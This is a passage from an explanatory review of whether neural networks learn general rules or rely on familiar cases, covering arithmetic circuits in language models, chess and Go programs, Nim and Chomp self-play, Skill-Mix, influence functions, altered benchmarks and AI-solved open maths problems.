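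A modest number of heuristics can cover a very large number of problems. For example, there are 500,500 subtraction problems that use whole numbers below 1,000 and have no negative results. A network could solve all of them with 110 units, of which 100 each detect a band of ten results, such as 150 to 159, and ten each detect a last digit. For 226 − 68, the band unit and the last-digit unit both raise the score of 158, and no other answer has its score raised by more than one unit. Each band applies to about 5,000 problems on average, so a network could learn it from a small sample of them, and it could learn the bands one at a time.

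Such a collection would pass any random test within its range, and even a structured holdout if every unit had learned its whole pattern. But it would have no unit for a result of 1,000 or more, where the school method just adds another column. Nikankin and colleagues also found that some real units don't respond to every problem that fits their pattern. On average, Llama 3 8B had more relevant heuristics for problems it got wrong than for problems it got right, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

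The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A unit that detects results ending in 8 could do so by responding to one part of the period-10 circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important units do follow waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. The accounts disagree about how the models combine the two numbers. A clock combines every pair in the same way, whereas a bag of heuristics needs a separate detector for each pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step, so the evidence needed to settle the disagreement is missing. GPT-J also gets about a fifth of sums below 100 wrong, so if it has a clock, the clock is unreliable. Both studies used numbers that the models read as single tokens, and a model that reads digits one at a time must need additional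 steps.

A model can also change its method during training. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a small transformer from scratch on arithmetic worked left to right, following an Indonesian teaching method. The model first learned to follow the steps, and later began to recall intermediate results without working them out. It solved over 80 per cent of new problems. This order is the reverse of grokking, where memorised answers come first. Schoolchildren make a similar change when they work out 7 + 8 at first and later remember the answer, while still knowing how to add.

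### Symbolic structure and new combinations

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a broader idea, which is that networks represent structured inputs as parts tied to positions. In "cats chase dogs", the parts are the words and the positions are subject, verb and object. On this hypothesis there is one vector for each part and one for each position. The network's vector for the whole input is the sum of the products of each part with its position, apart from a fixed linear transformation. For lists of letters with positions counted from the left, this implies

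QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ,

the same kind of arithmetic that works for coloured shapes in image networks.

They fitted a formula of this kind to a trained network's internal vectors, then replaced those vectors with the formula's. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They also edited single parts of the vectors. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 in the internal vectors with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90 per cent.

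The structure seems to be real but noisy. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from a language model's vector for the final full stop. It got 71 per cent of sentences exactly right with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent with the formula's cleaner versions of those vectors.

These results seem to conflict with the many experiments in which networks fail on new combinations. In one by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build compositional vectors only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns a separate vector for each word. Its vectors roughly satisfy king − man + woman = queen. But if "queen" had been missing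 from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, even if the vectors for the other words were still neatly arranged.

In one test, they fitted the formula without any list that had C in third place. In nearly every type of network, it still predicted the vectors for such lists better than chance. This shows that the network doesn't store "C in third place" as an unrelated item. It doesn't show what the network would do with a combination that was new to it, because the lists were withheld only from the formula and the network had trained on them. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was again an exception, since the formula did not clearly beat chance on withheld combinations.

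The explanation is still a thought experiment. To test it, one could withhold a combination from the network's own training and compare the vector the network produces for it with the one the formula predicts. If the vector is wrong, the explanation is right. If the vector is correct but the answer is wrong, the error arises in the later layers.

### Probes, interventions and proofs

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Gray's probes did no better than chance at reading the XOR of three cells after his network's first layer, but after the second they were right 98 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of where the value first becomes easy to read, but it doesn't show that the network uses the value. Orderly representations can also exist without a working rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay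 that began to generalise and then went back to memorising, although its numbers still followed periodic patterns.

Interventions are stronger evidence because researchers change something inside the network and measure the effect on its answers. They can show that a network depends on its helix or on a particular group of units, but their coverage can be limited. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, ran their patching experiments only on problems that the models had answered correctly, so the results explain how the models reach right answers but give little evidence of how many inputs the mechanism handles. Interventions may also fail to single out one mechanism, since different circuits, such as the clock and the pizza, can compute the same function.

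Compact proofs use an understanding of the circuit to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs without running the network on each one. Checking a network that adds modulo 113 by brute force means comparing the right answer's score with those of 112 wrong answers for each of 12,769 input pairs, or about 1.4 million comparisons. In an ideal clock, the right answer's lead over a wrong one depends only on how far off the wrong one is, so 112 comparisons are enough. If one can prove that no score in a real network differs from its ideal value by more than e, and the smallest lead in the ideal clock is greater than 2e, then every answer is correct.

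Brute force can check all 12,769 pairs but not the 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers, where a proof would be most useful. The hard part of the proof is finding e. Nanda and colleagues' formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in their network's scores, but that is an average, and a proof needs a limit that holds in the worst case. Jason Gross and colleagues tried the approach in 2024 on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They found that understanding the network better gave shorter proofs and tighter guarantees, but that small errors without any pattern built up from step to step and weakened the guarantee. They regard this as a main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

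## Do game-playing networks know the game or its familiar positions?

Game-playing networks usually learn more than a stock of familiar positions but less than the whole game. A chess network can follow the rules on boards unlike any in its training but play much worse on them than on familiar ones. Programs for Go and Nim can keep winning while misjudging whole classes of legal positions.

### Why games make good tests

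Games suit this question because a network can't store every position, but a program can check its moves. Chess has more than 10^40 positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million of them from 10 million games on the website Lichess. They scored every legal move with Stockfish, a very strong chess program that searches ahead, and trained transformers to predict the scores. In new games from another month, only 14.7 per cent of positions had occurred in training, and most of those came from the first few moves.

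The largest chess model, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895 against humans without searching ahead. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent. Stored positions can't explain the model's rating. But the test games came from the same source as the training games, as in a random split, so the result doesn't show how well the model would play from positions that ordinary games never produce.

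### Chess boards that training left out

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model of the same size to name Stockfish's best move in each position. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In each of these, one side had more pieces of one kind than normal, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and turns into another piece.

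They then tested the model on the missing kinds of board and on stranger ones. The model chose from 1,968 conceivable moves, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice would be legal less than 2 per cent of the time.

| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
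| Puzzles with the missing piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks, 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Mészáros and colleagues distinguish rule extrapolation, which is making legal moves on unfamiliar boards, from strategy adaptation, which is finding good moves on those boards, where strategies that worked in training may no longer help.

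The evidence for rule extrapolation is good. In 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, the model made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, which is one that shields its own king from attack. Since 342 of the puzzles had a pinned piece, the model usually followed even this rule. Its success is compositional generalisation, because a third queen moves like any other queen and these boards therefore combine familiar parts in a new way.

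The shuffled starting positions are weaker evidence than they seem. Chess960 rearranges the pieces behind the pawns, but the pawns can make the same first moves in every arrangement. Mészáros and colleagues report that the model moved a pawn in 851 of the 959 positions and made a legal knight move in 74. The other 34 moves were illegal, so nearly a third of the model's 108 non-pawn moves broke the rules.

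Move quality is harder to judge, because Stockfish's first choice may be only one of several good moves. In the puzzles, which each have a single good move, the model's agreement with Stockfish fell by less than three percentage points. In ordinary game positions with extra pieces, it fell from 56 to 30 per cent. Mészáros and colleagues point out that late positions usually offer fewer good moves, which should make agreement easier. But a side with three queens can often win in many ways, and the training labels treated all forced wins as equal and broke ties arbitrarily. Some of the fall in ordinary positions may therefore be harmless disagreement.

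### Whole games from a shuffled start

Testing on whole games avoids this problem. Mészáros and colleagues entered their model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61 per cent in standard chess but 36 per cent in Chess960, although full-strength Stockfish had already played the first ten moves for both sides. Stockfish searches for moves in the same way from any starting position, so shuffling the pieces probably weakened the opponents little.

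The model also seems to have kept its opening habits. From the Chess960 starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares 72 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues also found that playing strength fell sharply in Chess960. Their smallest model, with 9 million weights, was rated 2054 in standard chess on Lichess but only 1539 in Chess960. A player rated 515 points below an opponent can expect to score about 5 per cent of the points against them. The program running the model allowed only legal moves, so the whole drop came from choosing worse legal moves.

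But Lichess rates the two variants separately, so the scales may differ. Mészáros and colleagues' model had similar Lichess ratings in both, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Its Chess960 opponents had a much higher average rating, and it lost 63 per cent of those games compared with 35 per cent in standard chess. The tournaments are better evidence because the opponents stayed the same.

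The model did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It came last against weakened versions of a related engine, winning 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. About 96 per cent of its moves were legal. A preference for capturing pieces, which ordinary chess also rewards, might explain why it did better as Black.

### A weakness in KataGo

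KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In Go, players place stones on a grid, and a player captures an opponent's connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring, which KataGo failed to defend. The strategy worked even when KataGo searched up to 10 million steps per move. One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

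KataGo's average strength did not reveal this weakness. It had learned by playing against itself, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that self-play gave it too little reason to explore these positions. Its way of judging whether a group is safe may work on nearly all the groups that normal games produce but fail on rings. The learning guarantee for a finite list of rules allows the same kind of failure, since all of a learner's errors can fall in one region of rarely seen inputs.

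KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, which had won 97 per cent of its games against an earlier version. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained program. They also tried a stronger defence, running nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained to resist them.

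| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

All of these adversaries again used rings, which differed in size or in the stones inside. Another adversary exploited an unrelated flaw and beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps. It led KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its input marked the moves that the rule forbids.

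Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Ring attacks beat that version as well, so convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness.

The defences stopped the known attack and made new ones somewhat less effective, but the newest version of KataGo tested, from May 2024, was still vulnerable. The repeated failures look like case-based reasoning, because training on some rings of stones protected KataGo only against similar rings, whereas humans find all the variants about equally easy to defend against. The adversaries' win rates don't measure how often KataGo errs in normal play, because each adversary trained specifically to find its mistakes.

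### Nim and its nim-sum

Unlike Go, Nim has a known formula for perfect play. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The nim-sum shows who is winning, and is calculated by writing the heap sizes in binary and taking the parity of each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the nim-sum is zero and the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win.

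Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, examine a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To win, the player must make every column even by flipping the eights, twos and ones digits of one heap. Only the heap of nine gets smaller when these digits are flipped, from 1001 to 0010, or 2, so the one winning move is to take seven counters from it. Any reply changes one heap and makes at least one column odd again, so the winner can keep restoring a nim-sum of zero until the counters run out.

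Zhou and Riis trained programs to play Nim in the style of AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself. A policy network suggests moves, a value network estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. In one position, the policy network assigned a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight counters, which loses because the opponent can reply by taking the whole heap of three. The value network correctly rated the resulting position as bad. Even so, the program tried the winning move only about nine times in more than 4 million search steps.

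### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent. An expert finds a best move in every position that legal play can reach. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one. A champion only has to remember to take the heap of two, because the players then take the heaps of one in turn and the opponent runs out of moves first. An expert must also know what to do when the heap of two remains but some of the heaps of one are gone, which depends on whether an odd or even number of them is left.

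Separate programs were trained on games with five, six and seven heaps, with 1, 3, 5 and so on counters in the starting heaps. Each program's playing strength was measured by an Elo rating against its own earlier versions.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of value network | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | rose quickly |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | rose more slowly |
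| 7 | 645,120 | near 50% | rose until about iteration 420, then levelled off |

With seven heaps, the program kept beating its earlier versions for a long time, even though its value network evaluated positions no better than chance. This was possible because beating an earlier version only requires making fewer mistakes. From the seven-heap starting position, the search missed all three winning moves even after 4 million steps.

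The 90 per cent accuracy with five heaps is weak evidence of learning. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero, so always answering "the player to move wins" would be right just as often. The policy network's results are better evidence, since a constant answer can't find the winning moves. Its choices were clearly better than random with five heaps but barely better with seven.

Zhou and Riis blame parity, which is hard for networks to learn, and ran two more experiments to support this explanation. In the first, they replaced both networks with lookup tables for the five-heap game. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy on both tasks, roughly twice the policy network's accuracy but no better than the value network's. This result supports their explanation for choosing moves but not for judging positions.

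In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, so the best strategy is always to take one counter. The program learned this within ten iterations. But this rule is far simpler than the nim-sum in every respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parity. Zhou and Riis also say they did not set out to prove that such programs can never master Nim.

In chess, search can hide similar errors in the network. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that mimics a small variant of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy network assigned half its probability to a losing pawn move, but a few steps of search found the right move.

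### Showing the previous position

A Nim player can choose the right move from the current heaps alone, but the task is easier for a network that is also given the previous position. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) explains why, using heaps of 3, 5 and 6, whose nim-sum is zero. If the opponent reduces the 5 to a 4, only the last binary digit of that heap changes. The reply must flip the last binary digit of another heap. Reducing the 3 to a 2 does this, leaving heaps of 2, 4 and 6, whose nim-sum is again zero.

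A network that can compare the current position with the previous one only has to find the heap that changed and match the change, and doesn't have to compute the parity of every column. Riis tested this on games with 20 heaps, using a million examples labelled with correct replies. A network that received only the current position did poorly, while one that also received the previous position learned to restore every column's parity to zero.

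The shortcut works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. A player who has reached such a position can use it to win, but it doesn't help in an arbitrary position, so a network that relies on it is closer to a champion than an expert. The network also learned from correct answers, and Riis doesn't claim that a program playing against itself would discover the method.

### Chomp and Connect Four

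Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested the same ideas in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, using Chomp and Connect Four, two games for which they had exact solvers. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a rectangular board and removes it along with everything below and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four.

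Kong and colleagues compared ordinary AlphaZero-style training with two variants. One, which they tried only on Chomp, also gave the network earlier positions. The other included correct moves from the solver in training. In each case, they checked 60 complete games and a small sample of positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in full games | Correct moves in random positions |
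|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | ordinary | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
| | earlier positions | 0 of 60 | 48% | 18% |
| | solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| | earlier positions | 0 of 60 | 46% | 29% |
| | solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |
| Connect Four | ordinary | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| | solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |

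Ordinary training did produce perfect play in sample games on square Chomp boards, which have a short winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, leaving two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows a comparably simple strategy for rectangular boards in general, so failure on them shows that the program plays imperfectly, but not that it missed a short rule as the Nim programs did.

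Earlier positions didn't help on the rectangular boards. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because a move in Chomp can change the possibilities across a large part of the board, so there is no simple local change to match as there is in Nim.

Training on the solver's moves worked much better. In Connect Four, it delayed the first mistake from about the second move of the game to about the sixth. On the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the program made no mistakes in 60 games from the start but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 random positions, as might be expected of a champion that isn't an expert. The pattern reversed on the 9 × 10 board, where the program made mistakes in 26 of 60 full games but none in 34 random positions. The samples are small, and the random positions may be easier than those in real games, so these results are weak evidence of how the program would do across all positions.

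Self-play may also train a network on wrong labels, because AlphaZero-style training counts a position as good if the player to move went on to win. Kong and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, players in completed games had won from 14 per cent of the positions that the solver rated as lost in Connect Four, but from only 3 to 4 per cent in Chomp. Wrong labels probably make learning harder, but they can't easily explain why Chomp had the lower share of correct moves.

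## Are large language models interpolating?

Large language models do more than blend the answers to similar questions in their training data. In 2026 they solved open problems in mathematics, which had no known answers. The evidence so far doesn't rule out that they did so mainly by recombining published methods. Sceptics often cite tests that alter familiar problems, but many of these tests measure something other than whether a model is interpolating.

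### What the sceptics claim

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the best-known sceptical description of a language model, calling it a "stochastic parrot". They meant a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", without reference to meaning. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, summarise the view as the claim that everything a model learns to do was already in its training text. This is a stronger claim than the original, because stitching can produce sequences that nobody has written.

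Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that ordinary neural networks generalise between their training examples but not reliably beyond them. In one of his examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. It then copies new even numbers correctly but gets the last digit of odd numbers wrong. The last digit corresponds to the frozen bit in Abbe and colleagues' experiments.

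François Chollet, who created the puzzle benchmark ARC, gave a subtler account in 2023. He compared a language model to a database of small programs, from which a prompt retrieves one program or a blend of several. On this account, a model interpolates between procedures as well as answers. Chollet also defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses somewhat favorably. By that standard, a model that does well after training on much of the internet has shown skill but not necessarily intelligence. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC in December 2024, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, so he didn't apply his 2023 description to every later model.

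These accounts were mostly about models that learned by predicting text. Current models also train by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so their successes don't show what text prediction alone could achieve.

A weaker view is that models produce new results by recombining known methods. If so, they should fail only where a solution needs a method that nobody has published, whereas models that can only blend stored answers should fail wherever similar questions have misleading answers or none at all.

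### Counting combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal offer a counting argument against the stronger view. They treat language as built from basic skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and assume that each short piece of text needs a random handful of them. The number of sets of k skills from a list of N is

N! / (k! × (N − k)!).

There are about 8 × 10^12 ways to choose five skills from 1,000. RedPajama, an open collection of training text, has at most about 5 × 10^10 sentences, according to *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). If every sentence showed a different set of five skills, the collection would cover only 0.6 per cent of the sets. A model that could handle a tenth of all sets must therefore have learned most of that tenth without an example.

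The counting argument works only if most short texts show few skills. A text that shows ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 5 × 10^10 such texts could in principle cover every combination.

Arora and Goyal also predict that models improve at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills. Under the scaling law they use, a tenfold increase in both weights and data roughly halves the avoidable part of a model's prediction error, which should let the model handle about twice as many skills at once. But the prediction depends on the assumption that text mixes skills at random, and it doesn't explain how a network combines them.

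Yu and colleagues turned the idea into a test. They picked k skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, then asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic that showed every skill. One task was to write about duelling while using a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that victory was as certain as an object falling and that only uneven ground could explain a defeat.

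The table gives the share of tasks on which the best of three answers earned full marks from GPT-4. The strict version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill the answer mentions by name.

| Model and version | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
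| GPT-3.5, original | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, strict | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

A list of 101 skills has only about 79 million sets of five, so counting sets can't show that any of them was new to GPT-4. Yu and colleagues instead estimated how often the skills occur in text. Suppose a sentence shows a given skill with probability p and a given topic with probability q, independently of one another. The share of combinations that a collection of L sentences contains is then at most

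p^k × q × L.

With their estimates for the strict version (p = 0.0144, q = 0.0022 and L = 5 × 10^10), this is about 7 per cent for five skills and 0.1 per cent for six. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent with five skills and 8 per cent with six. At least two fifths of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, were therefore on combinations missing from the collection.

The six-skill result is much safer than the five-skill result. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. If the collection were ten times larger, the limit would rise to 70 per cent for five skills, far above GPT-4's score, but only to 1 per cent for six.

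In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on texts that combined up to three skills. The model got better at combining four and five skills. It also got better at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning, so it had learned something about combining skills in general.

Passing Skill-Mix shows that a model can produce combinations of skills that weren't in its training text, which refutes the claim that everything it does was already there. The model may still rely on similar cases, which is a weaker claim. Kamb and Ganguli's formula for image generators makes millions of new pictures out of patches from two training images, and a language model could likewise write a paragraph about duelling by taking the metaphor from one text and the syllogism from another. Fitting those pieces together in a few sensible sentences is harder than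 matching patches, but the weaker claim also predicts that models can recombine known skills.

### Which documents shape an answer

Hu and colleagues tested for case-based reasoning by removing similar cases and training again. Nobody can afford to do that for every document in a large model's training data, but Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect. Their method, called influence functions, calculates how the log-probability f of an answer would change if a document x counted slightly more in training:

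influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for its error on the document. The last term gives the direction the document pushes the weights. H describes how steeply the total error rises when the weights move, which limits how far they shift. The first term converts that shift into a change in the answer's score.

They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and to 5 million of the models' training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

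The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, whatever numbers they contained. Many of the top documents for these questions showed how to calculate a slope with a formula or a program.

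The estimates seem to reflect real influence. When Ruis and colleagues removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from a smaller training set and retrained a model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

This is good evidence that the models don't look up the answers to such questions. It is weaker evidence against interpolation in general, because a model could interpolate from worked examples with different numbers. A model that had learned the formula for a slope and a model that blended many worked slope calculations would both depend on those documents. The questions also came from types that the models answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens on unfamiliar ones. Research on arithmetic circuits inside language models has left a similar question open.

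### Changing a familiar problem

If a model relies on the answers to familiar problems, it should do worse when a problem is changed so that the familiar answer is wrong. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 eleven tasks with altered assumptions, including arithmetic in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops starting on each other's squares. GPT-4 generally did better than chance but consistently worse than on the usual versions.

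A year later, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, though the accuracy of the strongest barely fell. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis has learned subtraction but misjudged what the question is asking, possibly because remarks in school problems usually matter.

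Small models tend to use a cruder method. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave three models with one to three billion weights a partly completed solution to a word problem and asked only for the final answer. Qwen and Llama were almost always right when the working was complete and correct. Liu then altered the end of the working.

| Working supplied | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
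| None | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the final number | 40% | 18% | 6% |

When the working they were given ended in a wrong number, Qwen and Llama copied that number more than 90 per cent of the time. Removing the number helped, so the models could sometimes finish the calculation but didn't when there was a number to copy. The copying also occurred when the models wrote their own working, and on GSM-Symbolic.

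"Copy the last number" is a very short rule that gives the right answer whenever the working is right, so it is a shortcut rather than interpolation. It resembles the rule learned by the transformer that returned the smaller of two inputs instead of their product. Liu limits his claim to this last step and makes none about how the models produce the working. Models with seven or eight billion weights were already more selective and rejected the planted number at least 70 per cent of the time.

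The most widely discussed test of this kind is probably *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

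Alex Lawsen replied that the test itself caused part of this collapse. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves, far too many to write out within the experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river, and a boat that holds three can't take six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules. The test included some of these unsolvable instances and counted every failure to solve them as an error.

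The reply doesn't explain everything, because accuracy had collapsed by about ten discs, and the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs fit within the limit. But writing out a thousand moves without a mistake is hard even for a system that has the rule. With 99.9 per cent accuracy on each move, the whole list would be right only 36 per cent of the time, and with 99 per cent accuracy it would almost never be right. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse from a system that follows the right procedure imperfectly, like the child who sometimes forgets a carry. A system with no procedure could also produce this collapse, so a score for the whole list can't distinguish between the two.

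### Right once or right every time

A model's accuracy on a single try can hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026, so the set is not a fair sample of easy questions.

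The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family. For the weakest model, the gap between what it could solve at least once and what it solved consistently was 80 percentage points.

Random slips could account for the other 14 per cent of families, so that figure does not show that the best models lack the rule for them. If each answer independently had a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, at least one error would appear in 11 per cent of sets of four answers and 39 per cent of sets of sixteen. The top models could also solve every family when given four tries, so they seem to have the ability but not always use it.

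Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A model may miscount the steaming mugs in a picture because it can't tell which ones are steaming, even if it knows how to count. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise found consistent weaknesses in a set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily. Most of the remaining gap therefore concerns visual perception, which the debate over rules and similar cases does little to explain.

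People are inconsistent too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers asked people everyday questions such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. They later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. The first and second answers agreed only moderately, so some errors were probably lapses. If we treated every inconsistency as the lack of a rule, we would also have to conclude that these people don't know left from right.

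### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a better test of whether models only blend stored answers, if the problems really are open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 supposedly open conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 the team reported solutions to four of them, along with old, forgotten solutions to nine others, which were therefore not open.

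The unit distance problem is a much clearer case. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in 1946 he conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians generally believed him. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

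Blending what people had written about the problem would have given the wrong answer, just as every nearest neighbour does when the hidden pattern is a parity. One such result is enough to refute the claim that language models can only blend stored answers, as one of Gray's small networks was enough to refute it for transformers in general. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also treats such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

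In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the 4,000 open problems its model had attempted (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). It classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, and for 42 per cent it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A system that shuffled known steps at random and used a checker to discard the failures would sometimes find a proof, but too rarely to explain these successes. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10^100 candidates, far too many to search in the three hours or so of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing that each result took on average. The model must therefore have been choosing its steps well.

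Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples. This doesn't support another suspicion, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need only one lucky construction.

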